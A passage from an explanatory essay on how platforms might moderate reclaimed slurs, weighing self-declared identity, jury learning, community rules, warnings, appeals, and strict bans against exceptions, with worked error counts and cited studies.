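A platform could instead let people declare their membership. This gives users control over the information, but many who reclaim a slur would not want to tell a company about their sexuality. If half of the 80 in-group speakers in the example declared themselves and the platform removed everyone else's posts, it would still remove 40 greetings. Each insulter who falsely claimed to be gay would add another error. This is still better than the 80 errors from removing all 100 posts, but most of the greetings removed would come from people who aren't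 out.

Information about the conversation is less intrusive than information about the speaker. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues cite research on Spanish-language hate speech about the pandemic, where adding context such as threads and topics raised macro F1 by up to 5.5 points. That research didn't concern reclaimed slurs, but a friendly reply could help a system recognise a slur used as a greeting without guessing anyone's sexuality.

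### Keeping annotators' disagreement

MultiPRIDE merged five people's answers into one label for each post, as most training collections do. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the answers separate. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a post. An operator then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example half Black women, and the software combines those jurors' predicted answers.

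In an invented example, 30% of gay users would remove a certain greeting that contains the f-slur, and 60% of users overall would. On a jury of 12 typical gay users, about four vote for removal and the post stays up. On a jury of 12 typical users overall, about seven do, and it comes down. Jury learning requires the operator to state whose judgments count, a choice that is implicit in the training data of an ordinary classifier. The operator still has to defend that choice, and a majority of the targeted group can still outvote its other members.

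Chance and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same texts performed differently depending on the first language, age and education of the annotators who labelled them. This supports the idea behind jury learning, but it doesn't show that the method would reduce wrongful removals of reclaimed slurs.

The MultiPRIDE posts could provide a test because the organisers recorded the gender, sexual orientation, age and birth country of 165 annotators, who judged an average of about 150 posts each. Researchers could first check whether a model predicts individual answers better than the majority label does, and then whether LGBTQ juries leave up more reclaimed posts than mixed juries. The English posts would be the most interesting because annotators disagreed about them so much.

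Some methods instead remove disagreement. Challenger's designers used software to find training posts whose labels looked like mistakes, and discarded them. This is sensible if an annotator clicked the wrong button, but it could also delete examples the classifier needs, such as a post whose label looks odd because gay readers understood a joke that others missed.

Jury learning also intrudes less on users' privacy, because it requires identity information only about annotators, who can consent and be paid. But jurors who see only the text cannot distinguish a greeting from an identically worded insult any better than a classifier can.

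### Rules set by each community

A platform can also let communities set their own thresholds or word lists. Volunteer moderators on Reddit already write rules for their own forums, and a language model could moderate each forum under its own written policy. A forum for gay men could permit the f-slur among its members while the rest of the site banned it.

This approach uses a post's location as evidence of its meaning. In the earlier example of a group forum and replies to strangers, knowing the location reduced the errors from 100 to 40. The approach also doesn't require files on individual members, although forum membership may itself reveal something about them.

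A forum of white nationalists could also vote to permit slurs. The platform would therefore have to set a minimum standard or decide which communities may make exceptions, and the second option again raises the question of who belongs to a group. A joke written for 200 forum members may also be reposted to thousands of strangers, an audience the forum's rule doesn't fit. Sites with a single public feed would have trouble even deciding which community's rule applies.

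### Warnings, filters and appeals

A platform that can't tell whether a post is a greeting or an insult could do something milder than removing it, such as covering it with a warning that readers can click through. Let $p$ be the probability that the post is an insult. If wrongly covering a greeting does harm $w$ and a covered insult still does harm $m$, the expected harm of covering the post is

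$$(1-p)w + pm.$$

If $p$ is the probability that a post is an insult, leaving it up has an expected harm of $pM$ and removing it has an expected harm of $(1-p)W$, where $M$ is the harm of a missed insult and $W$ is the harm of a wrongful removal. Covering the post has an expected harm of $pm + (1-p)w$, where $m$ is the harm of an insult that is covered but not removed, and $w$ is the harm of covering a post that isn't an insult. Suppose $M$ and $W$ are both 1, $w$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4. Covering the post is the best choice when $p$ is between 0.25 and about 0.67. The platform should leave the post up when $p$ is below that range and remove it when $p$ is above.

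Warnings are therefore most useful for doubtful posts. But the numbers here are invented, and a platform would need to measure the real ones. If readers rarely click through, a drag performer could lose nearly as many bookings from a warning on her post as from its removal. Her audience might also take the warning to mean that she had done something wrong, which would be particularly unfair if the platform's policy allowed the post.

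User-set filters let readers decide what to hide. Someone who never wants to see the f-slur can hide every post that contains it, regardless of who wrote it or why. Such a filter needs only a list of words, so the platform does not have to guess intent or profile speakers. But many people never change their settings, so if the filter is on by default, people who reclaim slurs could lose much of their audience without being notified.

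Appeals let users supply information about themselves that the software lacked. The Oversight Board has urged Meta to let users name an exception that applies to their post when they appeal. They would give this information voluntarily and about a single post, which is much less intrusive than estimating everyone's identity in advance, though they may still have to come out to a reviewer they don't know. The reviewer also can't easily check whether the claim is true.

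Even a good appeals process restores only some of the posts that were wrongly removed. If a platform wrongly removes 1,000 reclaimed posts, a fifth of the authors appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 160 posts return and 840 stay down. To measure what the exception option adds, a platform could offer it to a random half of the people who appeal. It would then have to compare how many permissible posts and how many real insults reviewers restored in each half, because a process that granted every appeal would look excellent if the platform counted only successful appeals.

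### The case for a strict rule

A platform could instead ban listed slurs for everyone. Intent is difficult to verify even for a careful reader, and a large platform has too many posts to read each one carefully. When members of the targeted group disagree about a post, asking a better-informed moderator may not help. A ban is also cheap and easy to explain, and it doesn't require the platform to know anyone's race or sexuality. Cardiff University's *What's to ban* (2020) argues against flat bans but concedes that they make hard decisions easier and save companies time and money.

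Any exception also gives abusers something to imitate, such as a rainbow flag in a profile. The hostile tweets that AIWizards misclassified as reclaimed show that software can apply an exception badly. They aren't evidence of deliberate exploitation, because the people who posted them could not have known about the system. Supporters of a strict rule would need to show how often people falsely claim an exception and how much abuse stays up as a result.

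*Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), by the psychologists Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska, reports three experiments on bystanders in Poland. According to PsyPost, 489 heterosexual adults thought they were testing audio software. Some heard neutral statements about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur and were told that the recording came from either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering.

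Conservatives and moderates who heard the slur in the pride setting later rated ordinary anti-gay abuse as less offensive, and expressed less acceptance of gay people, than did those who had heard neutral statements. Liberals showed no significant effect. In a second experiment, with 242 conservatives, the slur again made them less sensitive to abuse. A third experiment tested 181 gay participants. Hearing the slur in a pride setting lowered their mood about as much as hearing it as ordinary hate speech. Neither version reduced their sense of personal power or increased their internalised homophobia.

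These results suggest that a friendly setting doesn't make a slur harmless to everyone who hears it. But the listeners apparently relied on a description of the setting to know that the slur was reclaimed. A real greeting between friends also has an affectionate tone and a friendly reply, which might change how it affects people. The participants were overhearing strangers, so the third experiment can't show how a gay man feels when his own friend greets him this way. The research also covered only homophobic language, in a country with widespread hostility towards LGBT people.

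If the effect does occur online, filters would solve only part of the problem. Gay users who find the word upsetting could hide it, but the conservatives who became less sensitive to abuse would have little reason to turn on a filter.

### The case for exceptions

A ban on a slur most restricts the people it is meant to protect, since they have the most reason to reclaim the word. Cardiff University says a ban also makes it harder to record a group's history. In 2017, Facebook removed a post in which the lawyer Brooke Oliver described winning a trademark case for Dykes on Bikes, a motorcycle group that has reclaimed the slur in its name. The next year, Instagram removed a post featuring "I want a president", a 1992 poem by the activist Zoe Leonard.

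A platform could keep a ban on using a slur as a greeting and still make exceptions for history, art and names. Those exceptions would be easier to apply because a moderator can often recognise a poem or look up an organisation without investigating the poster. The ban would still apply to friends who use the slur with each other.

Cardiff University also argues that reclamation can make a word harmless only if the new use becomes widespread, and that social media helps to spread it. This conflicts with the Polish experiments, because the publicity that reclamation needs also exposes bystanders to the word, but both could be right. A slur might upset people and encourage prejudice for years before the new meaning takes over, as it eventually did for many speakers with "queer". An experiment with short audio clips can't detect a change that takes decades, but one successful word doesn't show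 that others will follow it.

Supporters of exceptions would therefore need evidence that leaving such posts up helps make a word less hurtful, or that removing them does lasting harm to the group. They would also have to show that moderators can apply an exception without excusing much real abuse. The MultiPRIDE results provide some support for this in Italian and very little in English.

The argument for community control is that the people who bear both kinds of error should choose between them. Members don't have to agree, because a forum can vote on a rule, but the losing side then gets a rule it dislikes. A trans member who regards the f-slur as a word for cisgender gay men may not feel safer just because gay men voted to allow it. Researchers running a trial would have to ask the outvoted members, including those who had already left the forum, whether the community's rule had treated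 them better than the platform's.
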